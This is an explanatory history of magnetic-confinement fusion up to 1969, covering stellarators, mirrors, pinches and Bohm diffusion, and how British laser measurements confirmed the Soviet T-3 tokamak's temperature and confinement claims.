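# The 1968 Soviet T-3 tokamak result and fusion research's convergence on one confinement concept

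## How physicists tried to confine fusion plasmas before 1968

Nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the stars, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Since the early 1950s physicists have tried to control it on Earth to generate electricity. For most of that time their leading machine has been the tokamak, a ring-shaped Soviet design that uses magnetic fields to trap plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from nuclei. Its lead dates from 1968, when physicists at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow reported that their T-3 tokamak held a plasma at about ten million degrees, far hotter than in any comparable machine. A British team confirmed the result in 1969. Princeton rebuilt its own machine, the main American rival, as a tokamak, and over the next two decades most other magnetic designs lost their American funding.

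Before 1968, the tokamak was one of several fusion designs, and it was not the favourite. Some physicists have since argued that the field settled on it too early and suffered badly as a result. Critics now fear that research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended, is similarly crowded into a few lines of work.

### Heat and insulation

Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at high speed, which in a gas requires a high temperature. *Lyman Spitzer Jr. \*38’s Stellarator* (Ellis, 1958) told Princeton's alumni that a reasonable target was about 100 million degrees. Physicists usually give plasma temperatures in electronvolts, where 1 eV is about 11,600 degrees and 1 keV is about 11.6 million. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) puts the useful range for a mixture of deuterium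 and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, at roughly 10 to 30 keV.

A fusion plasma must be hot, dense enough for frequent collisions, and able to keep its heat long enough for the reactions to release as much energy as was used to heat it. The British physicist John Lawson worked out these requirements in 1955. The energy confinement time measures how well the plasma is insulated, and equals its stored heat divided by the rate at which it loses heat. Density and confinement time can compensate for each other, so a plasma with half the density can still meet the requirements if it keeps its heat twice as long. Neither can substitute for temperature, and Wurzel and Hsu warn readers to check temperature separately in any claim of progress.

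No solid vessel can hold such a plasma, since every known material would vaporise at that temperature. Stars confine plasma by gravity. On Earth the obvious tool is a magnetic field, because charged particles cannot move freely across one and instead spiral along its field lines. In 1950 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov estimated the radius of this spiral. In a 5-tesla field at 50 keV, it is about 1 centimetre for a deuterium nucleus and less than 1 millimetre for an electron. A collision shifts a particle sideways by only about that distance, so a plasma a few metres across should leak slowly. Much of the early optimism rested on this reasoning.

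### The ring and the twist

A straight magnetic tube confines plasma at its sides but lets it escape through the ends. The natural remedy is to bend the tube into a closed ring, or torus, but a simple torus also fails to confine the plasma, and the reason it fails shaped the design of nearly every later machine.

Coils wrapped around a ring sit closer together on the inner side, so the field is stronger there. By Ampère's law, its strength is B = μ₀I/(2πR), where μ₀ is the magnetic constant, I the total current in the coils and R the distance from the ring's central axis. A particle circling in this field turns more tightly where the field is stronger, so its loops do not close and it drifts vertically. The drift speed is mv²/(2qBR), where m is the particle's mass, q its charge and v its speed across the field. In a 5-tesla ring 3 metres in radius, a deuterium nucleus with 10 keV of energy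 in its motion across the field drifts at nearly 700 metres a second from this effect alone. It would cross a metre of plasma in about 1.5 milliseconds.

The direction of the drift depends on the sign of the charge, so nuclei collect at the top of the ring and electrons at the bottom, or the reverse. The separated charges set up a vertical electric field. An electric field E at right angles to a magnetic field B makes all particles drift in the same direction at speed E/B, whatever their charge. Here that direction is outward, so the whole plasma moves into the outer wall.

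The solution is to twist the field lines so that they wind around the tube as they run along it. A particle following such a line spends part of its trip in the upper half of the tube and part in the lower. An upward drift carries it away from the centre in the upper half and back towards the centre in the lower. *An Introduction to Stellarators* (2019) compares this to honey on a dipper, which stays on only if someone keeps turning it. In electrical terms, as *Axisymmetric equilibria with pressure anisotropy and plasma flow* (2016) explains, twisted lines join the top of the plasma to the bottom, so the separated charges run along them and short-circuit. Physicists call the amount of twist the rotational transform, which is the number of times a line goes round the tube the short way for each trip round the ring the long way.

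*Simulations of poloidal flow stabilization of ballooning modes* (2024) distinguishes the tokamak from the stellarator by the source of the twist in the magnetic field. In a tokamak, a strong electric current runs through the plasma along the ring. The current makes a magnetic field that circles the tube the short way, and this combines with the field of the coils to form a spiral. A transformer drives the current, with the plasma acting as its secondary winding, and the current also heats the plasma as it would heat a wire. However, a transformer works only in pulses. A stellarator's twist comes from outside the plasma, so it needs no large plasma current and can in principle run continuously. The first stellarators produced the twist by bending the whole tube into a figure-8, so that the drifts in one U-bend cancelled those in the other. Later ones kept a flat racetrack shape and added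 coils that wound around the tube like a corkscrew. Both designs are harder to build than a plain ring.

The tokamak's current brings a danger of its own. If a column of plasma carrying a current bends slightly, the current's field bunches up on the inside of the bend and pushes it further out. This is the kink instability. Whether it grows depends on the safety factor,

q = rB_t / (RB_p),

where r is the radius of the plasma column, R the radius of the ring, B_t the field along the ring and B_p the field around the column. The formula is a count of turns. While a field line winds once around the column, a distance of 2πr, it advances 2πr × B_t/B_p along the ring, and dividing by the ring's length, 2πR, gives the number of trips it makes the long way for each turn the short way. The safety factor is thus the rotational transform upside down. The most dangerous kink follows the spiral of the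 field lines, because it then hardly has to bend them. If q at the plasma's edge is above one, a single turn of that spiral is longer than the whole ring, and the kink does not fit.

Martin Kruskal at Princeton and Vitalii Shafranov in Moscow each found this limit. Because B_p rises with the current, the limit caps the current at 2πr²B_t/(μ₀R). TMP, a porcelain-chambered forerunner of the tokamak, had a ring radius of 0.8 metres, a column radius of 0.13 metres and a field of 1.5 tesla (Smirnov, 2009, *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990*), so its cap was about 160,000 amperes. Its rated current was 250,000 amperes, and its plasma was violently turbulent. Later Soviet machines ran at lower currents in stronger fields.

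### Mirrors and pinches

A magnetic mirror is a straight tube with stronger fields at its ends, meant to keep the plasma in. As a particle moves into a stronger field, its energy stays fixed, and so does the ratio of its squared sideways speed to the field strength. Its sideways speed must therefore grow at the expense of its forward speed, until the particle stops moving forward and turns back. A particle that travels almost straight along the field has too little sideways motion to be turned back, so it escapes, and collisions keep knocking others into the same escape path. In early mirrors the plasma also tended to swap places with the field around it and spill out sideways. In 1961 Mikhail Ioffe, at the Kurchatov Institute, reported that he had fixed this with extra coils that made the field rise in every direction away from the plasma. By 1965 six machines had tried the method. Spitzer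 and Frieman, in *Report from Culham*, their review of that year's international conference in England, put the average gain in density or holding time at about a factor of five, though plasma still leaked through the ends.

In a pinch, a current through the plasma creates a magnetic field that squeezes the plasma inward, so no strong outside field is necessary. Pinches were attractive because, according to the Bennett relation, the temperature of a given amount of plasma rises with the square of the current. Soviet physicists put their main effort into pinches in the early 1950s, and in July 1952 one group began detecting neutrons, a possible sign of fusion. The excitement was brief, as pinches kinked or developed "sausage" necks, where the field was strongest and squeezed harder as the neck narrowed. These instabilities kept the temperature from rising with the current.

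The most famous pinch was ZETA, a large ring-shaped machine at Harwell in England. In January 1958 British newspapers wrongly reported that its ions, the bare nuclei in the plasma, had reached 300 eV, about 3.5 million degrees. Wurzel and Hsu's tables of past results list an ion temperature of 90 eV, an electron temperature of 30 eV and a confinement time of a ten-thousandth of a second.

### Princeton's stellarators and the Bohm formula

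Lyman Spitzer, an astronomer at Princeton, thought up the stellarator on a skiing holiday in the spring of 1951, after Argentina's president falsely announced that a physicist working for him had achieved controlled fusion. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which funded American fusion research until 1975, began paying for Spitzer's work that July. Johnson (2001) recalls in *The Evolution of Stellarator Theory at Princeton* that Spitzer planned four machines: a small Model A to show the principle, a Model B to study heating and confinement, a Model C as a quarter-scale prototype, and a Model D for industry to build as a power plant. By August 1954, Spitzer and a few engineers on loan had designed Model D, with a tube 165 metres long, 20,000 tons of magnet coils and about four times the output of the Hoover Dam. They assumed that the plasma would be stable and leak only through collisions.

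Spitzer knew that it might not. In a paper of July 1951, eight days after his first on the stellarator, he cited the physicist David Bohm, who had seen plasma cross a magnetic field in arc experiments much faster than collisions could explain. Bohm's rule gives the rate of spreading, the diffusion coefficient, as

D = kT / (16eB),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, e the charge of the electron and B the field strength. A plasma of radius a then lasts for a time of the order of a²/D. If collisions alone cause the leak, doubling the field cuts it to a quarter, and a hotter plasma leaks less. Under Bohm's rule doubling the field only halves the leak, and a hotter plasma leaks more.

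In a reactor at 10 keV and 5 tesla, the diffusion coefficient D would be 125 square metres per second, and a plasma 1 metre in radius would last around 8 milliseconds. Ellis had estimated that a reactor would need a few seconds. Even one second would require a plasma about 11 metres in radius, which is too large for a practical machine.

Princeton's stellarators kept losing plasma at close to the rate Bohm's formula predicts. Stix (1998), who built two of the machines, reviews them one by one in *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton*. Model A, a figure-8 of glass tube 5 centimetres across, began operating early in 1953 and showed that the shape worked at low magnetic field. One of the Model B machines reached 100 eV, but only briefly. Model B-3, the last of the figure-8s, ran from 1958 at up to 4 tesla. It lost plasma about three times as fast as Bohm's formula predicts and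 never held it for more than a few tens of microseconds.

In February 1955 the weapons physicist Edward Teller described an instability that would ruin confinement in a stellarator, and Spitzer stopped work on Model C. The Princeton theorists then calculated that corkscrew windings could suppress the instability, and the project resumed at an estimated cost of $34 million. Experiments on B-3, which also had such windings, found no benefit from them. Model C began operating in 1961. It was a racetrack 12 metres around, with a plasma 5 to 7.5 centimetres in radius, a field of 3.5 tesla and 4 megawatts of radio-wave heating. By 1969 the Princeton group reported an average ion temperature of 400 eV, but confinement was the main problem. Across a broad range of conditions, the confinement time rose in proportion to the field and fell in proportion to the electron temperature, as Bohm's formula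 predicts. Wurzel and Hsu list a confinement time of a tenth of a millisecond for Model C in 1969, the same as for ZETA twelve years earlier.

The experimenters were discouraged because nothing they changed seemed to affect the plasma losses. They had hoped that a plasma in a ring would become stable once no current ran along the magnetic field. At the 1965 conference, Spitzer reported that Model C lost plasma at the Bohm rate whether the experimenters heated it with a current, with either of two kinds of radio wave, or not at all. He called the cause a mystery. A later electron-beam search for flaws in the magnetic field did not find the cause either. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) describes Bohm diffusion as the sword of Damocles hanging over fusion research.

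The evidence that Bohm's formula was a universal law was weaker than the mood of the time suggests. Ioffe's stabilised mirrors did not follow it. A caesium plasma in a ring at Garching in West Germany also departed from it, appearing to leak at about a tenth of the predicted rate, and the Soviet tokamak group was claiming something similar. But the one large, well-studied ring outside the Soviet Union did follow the formula, so a physicist in 1965 could reasonably doubt the exceptions.

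### How the tokamak was nearly passed over

Little in this record suggested that the tokamak would prevail, and capable people on both sides considered the idea and decided not to pursue it.

In a paper of January 1952, Spitzer described a ring with a field from external coils and a current induced along the field lines, which would make the lines spiral. This was essentially the design later called the tokamak. He objected that such a current could not continue in a steady state, and that starting it quickly would probably set off oscillations in the plasma. He wanted a power plant that ran continuously, so he dropped the scheme within a paragraph. His first objection was sound, and the pulsed transformer remained a drawback of the design. But this was an objection to the tokamak as a finished power plant, and a much weaker reason not to try the scheme in an experiment, since nobody in 1952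 could yet hold a hot plasma.

In 1956 Princeton ran a tokamak without knowing it. Stix and a colleague, Richard Palladino, had built a modular stellarator called B-64, whose sections they could rearrange. They assembled it as a flat racetrack, in which the coils did not twist the magnetic field, and drove a strong current through the plasma. The current supplied the only twist. Four decades later, Stix called it America's first tokamak. Its ion temperatures exceeded 100 eV, compared with 50 eV in the machine's usual shape. But the next machine, B-65, also exceeded 100 eV, using corkscrew windings and radio-wave heating, so the temperatures gave no clear reason to prefer the plain racetrack.

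In Moscow the idea began with Sakharov and his former teacher Igor Tamm in 1950. Sakharov first thought of twisting the magnetic field with a current-carrying ring suspended inside the chamber, and then of inducing the current in the plasma itself. Within a couple of years most of the institute had switched to pinches, and only a small group under Igor Golovin and Natan Yavlinskii continued with the original approach. Golovin then left to build a large mirror machine. The remaining group's early toroidal experiments produced poor results, with temperatures stuck between 10 and 30 eV.

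When news of Britain's ZETA machine broke in January 1958, Shafranov and Stanislav Braginskii had to work out from newspaper reports what the British had built. They concluded that it was a type of tokamak. The scientific papers soon showed that they were wrong, but their analysis was useful to Yavlinskii, who was designing T-3, a relatively large new tokamak.

T-3 was nearly abandoned after the fusion powers declassified their work at a conference in Geneva in September 1958. Spitzer's stellarator was the most prominent exhibit there, and it impressed Igor Kurchatov, the head of the institute, who pressed Yavlinskii to build one instead of T-3. Yavlinskii asked Braginskii and Shafranov to compare the two designs. By Shafranov's account, they made two arguments for the tokamak. For a chamber of the same length, a tokamak has a wider tube than a stellarator, so the walls disturb the plasma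 less. And if a current through the plasma is the only means of heating, the tokamak has the advantage because it can carry more current.

Both were sensible engineering points, and the first was stronger than it looks. TMP's plasma was 13 centimetres in radius in a ring about 5 metres around, while Model C's would be at most 7.5 centimetres in radius in a ring 12 metres around. Even under Bohm's rule, where holding time grows with the square of the radius, TMP's plasma would last at least three times as long at the same field and temperature. The second argument held for Moscow, which in Shafranov's recollection had no other way to heat a plasma, but Princeton was already heating B-65 with radio waves and reported neutrons from it at the same Geneva conference. Neither argument was a reason to expect a tokamak to hold plasma longer than Bohm's formula predicted, the result that later made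 T-3 famous.

Few physicists outside Moscow noticed the distinction that Braginskii and Shafranov had drawn. As late as December 1967, Ohkawa and Rostoker, who were arguing for another kind of ring, listed Princeton's Model C and the "Tokomak" in Moscow as the two largest stellarators in the world.

Kurchatov let the work continue. Yavlinskii died in a plane crash in the summer of 1962, when T-3 was newly built, and his colleagues brought it into operation.

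## The T-3 temperature claim and its confirmation by British scientists, 1965 to 1969

T-3 was a machine of modest size. Its ring was about 1 metre in radius and held a plasma column 10 to 15 centimetres in radius, in a magnetic field of 2 to 2.5 tesla. Lev Artsimovich, who headed Soviet fusion research, described the Soviet tokamaks in a November 1966 lecture, published as *The Prospects of Investigations of the Problem of Controlled Nuclear Fusion* (Artsimovich, 1967). He gave their usual current as 100 to 250 amperes per square centimetre of the plasma's cross-section. In a column 10 centimetres in radius, that is a total of between 30,000 and 80,000 amperes.

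The current could not go much higher because, in a ring of this size at 2.5 tesla, the safety factor q falls to two at a current density of about 200 amperes per square centimetre. The theoretical limit for the worst kink is one, but Artsimovich's group had found by experiment that q had to be higher than that. Between one and two, a kink can still grow if it closes on itself after two trips round the ring.

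The same current heated the plasma. Electrons carried nearly all of it, and their collisions with the nuclei, or ions, turned its energy into heat. The electrons heated the ions slowly, because an electron passes on very little energy when it collides with a particle thousands of times heavier. Artsimovich put the ion temperature at no more than a third of the electron temperature. This kind of heating also weakens as the electrons get hotter, because the plasma's resistance falls as the 3/2 power of their temperature. A rise from 100 eV to 1 keV cuts the heat from a given current about thirtyfold.

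Reaching such temperatures had taken the Kurchatov group about fifteen years, and much of the work went into reducing impurities and correcting the magnetic field. In the early ceramic and glass chambers, the plasma knocked impurities off the walls and radiated its heat away. In 1958 and 1959 the group changed to thin metal chambers. Smirnov recalls that the one in the T-2 tokamak could be baked at up to 550 °C to drive off gas, and that radiation then took no more than 30 per cent of the heating power. But the plasma in the metal chambers still reached only 20 to 25 eV. The large gain came when the group corrected small errors in the magnetic field. A weak vertical stray field pushes the ring of current sideways towards the wall, and Shafranov and colleagues date the first success in cancelling it to 1962. By the time of the 1966 lecture, electron temperatures had reached 600 to 800 eV.

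### Ten times better than Bohm

Artsimovich first claimed unusually good confinement in 1965, at the international conference at Culham, Britain's fusion laboratory near Oxford. Shafranov and colleagues quote him as saying that the confinement time was "almost 10 times the Bohm limit". The Bohm limit is the longest confinement time that Bohm's formula allows.

Such a claim is easy to get wrong because plasma that escapes to the wall turns back into ordinary gas, drifts into the column and becomes plasma again. The density then hardly falls, so an experimenter who watches only the density will think the original plasma is still confined. The Soviet group had allowed for this. According to Spitzer and Frieman, it measured the returning gas with a fast pressure gauge and by counting the neutral atoms that flew out of the column when cold gas met hot ions.

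Spitzer, who summed up the experiments for the conference, accepted that the largest tokamak's reported losses were about a tenth of the Bohm value, but not that this showed Bohm diffusion to be absent. Losses in his own stellarators had ranged from one to three times the Bohm rate, so the tokamak's result could be a favorable extreme of the same variation. The number 1/16 in Bohm's formula was empirical, and nobody had derived it from first principles. Even with a different constant, the formula would still have implied poor prospects for reactors.

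Because the theory of plasma losses was so rough, Artsimovich proposed in his 1966 lecture to ignore any disagreement between calculation and measurement of less than a factor of three. The factor of ten he claimed for T-3 and the smaller TM-3 was well outside this margin. It applied to their best conditions, with a field above 2 tesla and electrons above a million degrees. He gave the ion lifetime as several milliseconds. The plasma kept 25 to 30 per cent of all the heat the current put into it. He called the result the main basis for "cautious optimism" about tokamaks.

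The better reply to Spitzer was how confinement changed with temperature. If Bohm's formula had the right form and only the wrong constant, confinement should still have worsened as the plasma got hotter. According to Smirnov, the main finding of the Soviet work in these years was that it did not. That finding depended entirely on knowing the temperature, and the evidence for the temperature was the weakest part of the Soviet case.

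### How the Soviet team inferred the temperature

No thermometer survives in a plasma at millions of degrees, and the Kurchatov group worked out the electron temperature from two electrical measurements.

One relied on the plasma's conductivity. The group calculated the resistance from the current and the voltage around the ring, then used the 3/2-power law to convert it to a temperature. The law holds for pure hydrogen, but impurities raise the resistance and make the plasma look cooler than it is.

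The other method used the plasma's diamagnetism. Each particle spiralling around a field line acts as a tiny loop of current, whose magnetic field opposes the one it circles in. Together they weaken the field inside the column by an amount that depends on the plasma's pressure, and a loop of wire around the tube detects the change. Dividing the pressure by the density gives an average temperature for the whole column. The pressure also gives the stored heat, from which the group calculated the energy confinement time.

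Artsimovich, Bobrovskii and Mirnov (1967), in *Thermal insulation of plasma in the "Tokamaks"*, applied the diamagnetic method to two tokamaks of very different sizes. In both, the energy confinement time was far above the Bohm value for most of each discharge. They also reported that the electron temperatures from the diamagnetic signal differed significantly from those they calculated from the conductivity. This gave sceptics a reason to doubt the result, because at least one of the two methods was inaccurate and the claim that confinement exceeded the Bohm value rested on the diamagnetic one.

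### The figures at Novosibirsk

The next international conference met in Novosibirsk, Siberia, from 1 to 7 August 1968. Later accounts, some of them published by ITER, the international project building a very large tokamak in France, describe a sensation there. In ITER's *August 1968*, the French physicist Jean Jacquinot remembers Artsimovich's talk as a thunderclap. The article gives an electron temperature above ten million degrees, or about 0.9 keV, held for 10 to 20 milliseconds. It gives no more than a million degrees and one millisecond for Princeton's stellarator.

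Kadomtsev (1969), in *Third International Conference on Plasma Physics and Controlled Nuclear Fusion Research*, gave a much calmer account at the time, telling Soviet physicists that "No sensational reports" came out of the meeting, which about 700 people had attended. Boris Kadomtsev was a leading theorist at the Kurchatov Institute and had every reason to praise the tokamak, but he listed it between two rivals, a magnetic mirror at Livermore in California and the theta pinch, in which a fast-rising field from an outside coil squeezes the plasma. The table below gives his figures. Its last column multiplies density by confinement time to allow for the trade-off between them.

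| | Temperature | Density (per cm³) | Confinement time | Density × time (s/cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2X mirror, Livermore | several keV | up to 5 × 10¹³ | 0.2 ms | 10¹⁰ |
| Soviet tokamak | 0.3–0.5 keV | up to 10¹⁴ | about 10 ms | 10¹² |
| Theta pinches | up to 1–2 keV | up to 10¹⁷ | about 0.01 ms | 10¹² |
| The goal | 10 keV | 10¹⁴ | about 1 s | 10¹⁴ |

On these numbers, the theta pinch matched the tokamak in the product of density and confinement time and was several times hotter. The mirror was also hotter than the tokamak. The products are upper estimates, because a machine need not reach its best density and its best confinement time in the same discharge. The tokamak's advantage was that it kept its heat fifty times longer than the mirror and a thousand times longer than the pinches. In a theta pinch, plasma escapes through the open ends of a straight tube.

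The temperature Kadomtsev gave is also well below the one people remember. Shafranov, who worked at the same institute, gives a mean electron temperature approaching 1 keV. Kadomtsev was most likely quoting the ion temperature, which the group measured at 300 to 400 eV, though caution may also have lowered the figure. Valery Chuyanov, then a young physicist at the Kurchatov, told ITER that the team deliberately announced lower figures than it had measured.

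Soviet physicists used the word "lifetime" both for the confinement time and for how long the plasma column lasted before the discharge ended. In *Heating of Ions in 'Tokamak' Machines*, Artsimovich gives the column a lifetime of about 50 milliseconds. This is clearly the duration, since his graph shows the ion temperature through most of it. The confinement time was the several milliseconds he gave in his 1966 lecture, or the 10 that Kadomtsev gave. A plasma can last for many confinement times if it is kept heated, so the 50-millisecond figure can't be used to test Bohm's formula.

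How far 10 milliseconds exceeds the Bohm value takes only a few lines to work out. At 1 keV and 2.5 tesla the diffusion coefficient is

D = kT / (16eB) = 1000 / (16 × 2.5) = 25 m²/s.

In a long cylinder whose wall absorbs whatever reaches it, diffusion empties the plasma in a time a²/(5.8D), where a is the radius. The 5.8 comes from the shape of the density profile, which is highest on the axis and zero at the wall. With a radius of 0.15 metres,

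0.15² / (5.8 × 25) ≈ 0.00016 seconds,

or 0.16 milliseconds. Artsimovich used almost the same expression, rounding the constants to give 3a²eB/kT. The confinement time reported at Novosibirsk was thus about 65 times the Bohm value. With Kadomtsev's lower temperature, say 0.4 keV, the Bohm time lengthens to 0.4 milliseconds and the ratio drops to about 25. Anyone who mistook the 50-millisecond duration for the confinement time would get a ratio of more than 300.

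These ratios, reached by 1968, are larger than the "almost 10" of 1965. The Bohm time shrinks as a plasma heats up, so the ratio grows if the real confinement time holds steady. For a column 10 centimetres in radius at a million degrees, the bottom of the range in Artsimovich's lecture, the Bohm time is about 0.8 milliseconds. Ten times that agrees with the several milliseconds he reported.

### The runaway-electron objection

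Physicists at Princeton did not believe the reported temperature. Smirnov writes that Spitzer had said before the Novosibirsk conference that the Soviet methods could not give reliable results. At the conference, Jacquinot watched Melvin Gottlieb, the director of the Princeton laboratory, argue heatedly with Artsimovich. Gottlieb said the Russians must have measured runaway electrons, and that putting a wire into the plasma would eliminate them and lower the temperature.

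Runaway electrons are a by-product of how a tokamak works. The transformer's electric field pushes every electron along the ring, and collisions hold most of them back. But the drag from collisions weakens as an electron speeds up, because it spends less time near each particle it passes. An electron that is moving fast enough gains more speed from the field than it loses to collisions, and keeps accelerating. In a ring 1 metre in radius, an electron close to the speed of light makes nearly 50 million laps a second. If the transformer supplies 2 volts per lap, the electron gains almost a million electronvolts in 10 milliseconds. A wire would catch such electrons because they pass the same places again and again.

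A few runaway electrons can badly distort a temperature inferred from a plasma's total energy or current. Suppose one electron in a thousand has 900 keV and the rest average 100 eV. The mean energy per electron is then 1 keV, ten times that of the ordinary plasma. At the densities in T-3, those few electrons would also carry about 90 amperes per square centimetre, much of the machine's current, with almost no resistance. The plasma would appear to conduct far better than it should at 100 eV, so a temperature calculated from its conductivity would be far too high.

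This would have invalidated the confinement claim as well as the temperature claim. If the ordinary plasma held only a tenth of the stored heat, its energy confinement time would have been nearer 1 millisecond than 10. Bohm's formula gives about 1.6 milliseconds for a plasma at 100 eV, so the tokamak would have been losing energy at roughly the Bohm rate, like Model C.

In the Soviet team's favour, the diamagnetic loop responds to motion across the magnetic field, and runaways travel mostly along it, so they would distort the diamagnetic temperature less than the example suggests. The ion temperature provided another check. Since 1962 a visiting group from Leningrad had measured it by a method that runaway electrons could not affect. Petrov, in *Leningrad Fiztekh Fellows in the tokamak team of Lev Andreevich Artsimovich (1962–1973)*, explains that even a very hot hydrogen plasma contains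 a few neutral atoms, which have about the same spread of energies as the ions. The magnetic field cannot hold these atoms, so they fly out, and an analyser beside the machine sorts them by energy. If collisions with electrons had heated the ions to 300 or 400 eV, the electrons had to be hotter still.

That "if" kept the argument open. Artsimovich himself thought that something besides collisions, connected with instabilities, was heating the ions at low density. Fusion physicists also remembered ZETA, where an indirect reading had led to a public embarrassment ten years earlier. Gottlieb wanted a measurement that would count the ordinary electrons, and the Soviet group did not have one.

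### Taking a temperature with a laser

Culham's physicists had spent about five years applying Thomson scattering to fusion plasmas, starting in 1964 with a laser that one of them, Mike Forrest, had built by hand. In *Plasma Diagnostics*, Morgan, Behn and Siegrist (1981) called Thomson scattering the most powerful laser method for studying plasmas.

When light passes through a plasma, its electric field shakes the free electrons, and each shaken electron sends out light in all directions. The ions are too heavy to respond noticeably. If an electron is moving, the Doppler effect changes the wavelength of the light it scatters, just as a siren changes pitch as it passes. The shift is towards the blue or the red depending on the electron's direction, so scattered light from a laser beam with a single sharp wavelength is spread over a band. The width of the band shows how fast the electrons are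 moving.

For an electron with speed v in the direction that matters, the shift is 2λ sin(θ/2) × v/c, where λ is the laser's wavelength, θ the angle between the beam and the line of sight, and c the speed of light. In a plasma at temperature T, the number of electrons with a given v falls off along a bell curve, and drops to 37 per cent of its peak at v = √(2kT/m), where m is the electron's mass. Putting this speed into the shift gives the half-width of the scattered spectrum:

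Δλ = 2λ sin(θ/2) √(2kT/mc²).

A ruby laser emits deep red light at 694 nanometres. For light scattered at 90 degrees, the half-width of the spectrum is about 61 nanometres at 1 keV and 19 nanometres at 100 eV. Even a crude spectrometer can easily distinguish the two.

Runaways cannot produce the wide spectrum, because each electron in the laser beam scatters roughly the same amount of light whatever its energy, so one electron in a thousand contributes about a thousandth of the light. In the example above, with 99.9 per cent of the electrons at 100 eV, the spectrum would be 19 nanometres wide with a faint addition from the runaways. The spectra of plasmas at 100 eV and 1 keV differ most far from the laser's wavelength. At a shift of 61 nanometres, a plasma at 1 keV gives 37 per cent of its peak brightness, and one at 100 eV gives less than 0.01 per cent. To produce the spectrum of a 1 keV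 plasma, most of the electrons would have to move as fast as electrons at 1 keV, and the plasma would then be at 1 keV for the purposes of confinement.

The scattered light is hard to measure because there is almost none of it. In a plasma with 2 × 10¹³ electrons per cubic centimetre, only about one photon in 75 billion scatters in each centimetre of the beam's path, and the collecting lens catches a small fraction of those. Light from two other sources also reaches the detector. The first is laser light that bounces off windows and walls. This stray light keeps its original wavelength, so experimenters can ignore the centre of the spectrum and use the wings, and they can measure what remains by firing the laser with no plasma in the chamber. The second is the plasma's own glow, which is harder to remove because it covers the whole range of wavelengths. The best remedy is a laser pulse short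 and powerful enough that the scattered light stands out above the glow while the pulse lasts.

The detectors also need calibrating. Experimenters find the temperature by comparing the light in several wavelength bands, so they have to know how sensitive each band's detector is, which they usually measure using a lamp with a known spectrum. They find the density from the total amount of light, and commonly calibrate this by filling the chamber with a gas of known density and measuring how much light it scatters. The temperature is more reliable than the density, because if the windows let through only half the light, the density is wrong by a factor of two but the shape of the spectrum barely changes.

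### The Culham team in Moscow

Artsimovich himself invited Sebastian "Bas" Pease, Culham's director, to send a team to Moscow with its laser to measure the electron temperature in T-3. It was a bold offer during the Cold War, because he would have had no room to dispute a low reading taken by foreigners in his own laboratory.

ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* tells the story largely from Forrest's memories. By December 1968 the UK Atomic Energy Authority had chosen its team. Nicol Peacock was a spectroscopy specialist, Peter Wilcock an inventive instrument engineer, and Forrest the laser expert. Derek Robinson, aged 27, was a theorist who had also worked on laser scattering. Harry Jones went as the technician, which explains why some accounts, such as ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War*, count a team of four, while others, such as UKAEA's *Mission to Moscow*,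 count five scientists.

They set up at the Kurchatov Institute in the spring of 1969 with 5 tonnes of equipment. T-3 had not been designed for use with a laser, so the team first had to open the ring to fit windows for the beam and a collimator, a set of apertures that restricts the light reaching the detector. They mounted the laser on vibration-resistant benches and had to steer its beam through a long series of optical parts to a precise spot in the plasma. The first attempts failed because the scattered light was too faint to distinguish from the background. Robinson led improvements to the ruby laser that raised its power about a hundredfold. By Forrest's account, the hosts were growing impatient and both sides were increasingly tense.

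The stronger laser gave a clear signal. By early August the team had fired it into 88 plasma discharges, or shots, and most of the measured temperatures were around ten million degrees. Each shot gave the temperature at one place and one instant, so the team needed many shots to follow the plasma through a discharge or to compare machine settings.

Robinson presented the results that autumn at a meeting on ring-shaped traps in Dubna, north of Moscow. The paper, *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), appeared in *Nature* in November and reported electron temperatures from 100 eV to 1 keV, at densities of 1 to 3 × 10¹³ per cubic centimetre. Ten million degrees is near the top of that range, so T-3 reached it only under some conditions.

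The paper also stated that the results agreed with those from other techniques wherever they could be compared directly. That qualification matters because a laser samples one small spot, while a diamagnetic loop averages over the whole column, which is hottest in the middle. But the agreement directly addressed Gottlieb's objection. If runaways had supplied most of the diamagnetic signal, the laser readings would have indicated a much cooler plasma than the loop readings did. Smirnov confirms that the laser readings were consistent with both the diamagnetic data and the analysis of escaping atoms.

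The test was convincing partly because the Soviet group ran the machine while the British brought and operated the instrument, which worked on a different principle from anything the Soviet group had used. Soviet physicists later repeated the measurement on TM-3 with their own laser scattering. *Measurement of the electron temperature and density distributions in the plasma* reports electron temperatures of 0.15 to 1.2 keV there, over a wider range of densities.

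Physics Today's *US Fusion Experimenters Want to Try Tokomaks Now* (1969) reported in July, four months before the *Nature* paper, that several American laboratories were proposing tokamaks after a visit by Artsimovich.

Tihiro Ohkawa of Gulf General Atomic, a company in California, also had a success at Dubna, and Physics Today's *Cold Octopole and Hot Tokomak Show Long Confinement Times* (1969) gave it equal billing with the tokamak. His machine was a multipole, a ring-shaped trap whose field comes from solid conductors inside the chamber, and it too had shown very long confinement times. In November he reported that a thin, cold plasma in it leaked only as fast as collisions between particles required. So in the same year, two different kinds of ring had held plasma longer than Bohm's rule predicted. The multipole came closer to the theoretical ideal, but only the tokamak had shown good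 confinement in a hot plasma.

### Ions, size and heating

Thomson scattering measures only electrons, so physicists still had to rely on the Soviet group's own evidence for the temperature of the ions, which are the particles that fuse. That evidence improved during 1969. In addition to escaping atoms, the group now detected neutrons from fusion reactions between deuterium nuclei, about a million in each discharge. Artsimovich reported satisfactory agreement between the ion temperatures derived from the neutron count and from the atom analyser, which were 300 to 400 eV during the 30 to 40 milliseconds in which he could measure both. The fusion rate rises very steeply with temperature, so even a rough neutron count gives a good estimate of the temperature. T-3's neutrons came from a steady plasma, not from brief instabilities as ZETA's had, and there were about as many as the plasma's temperature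 implied. A reactor would still need ions at least 25 times hotter.

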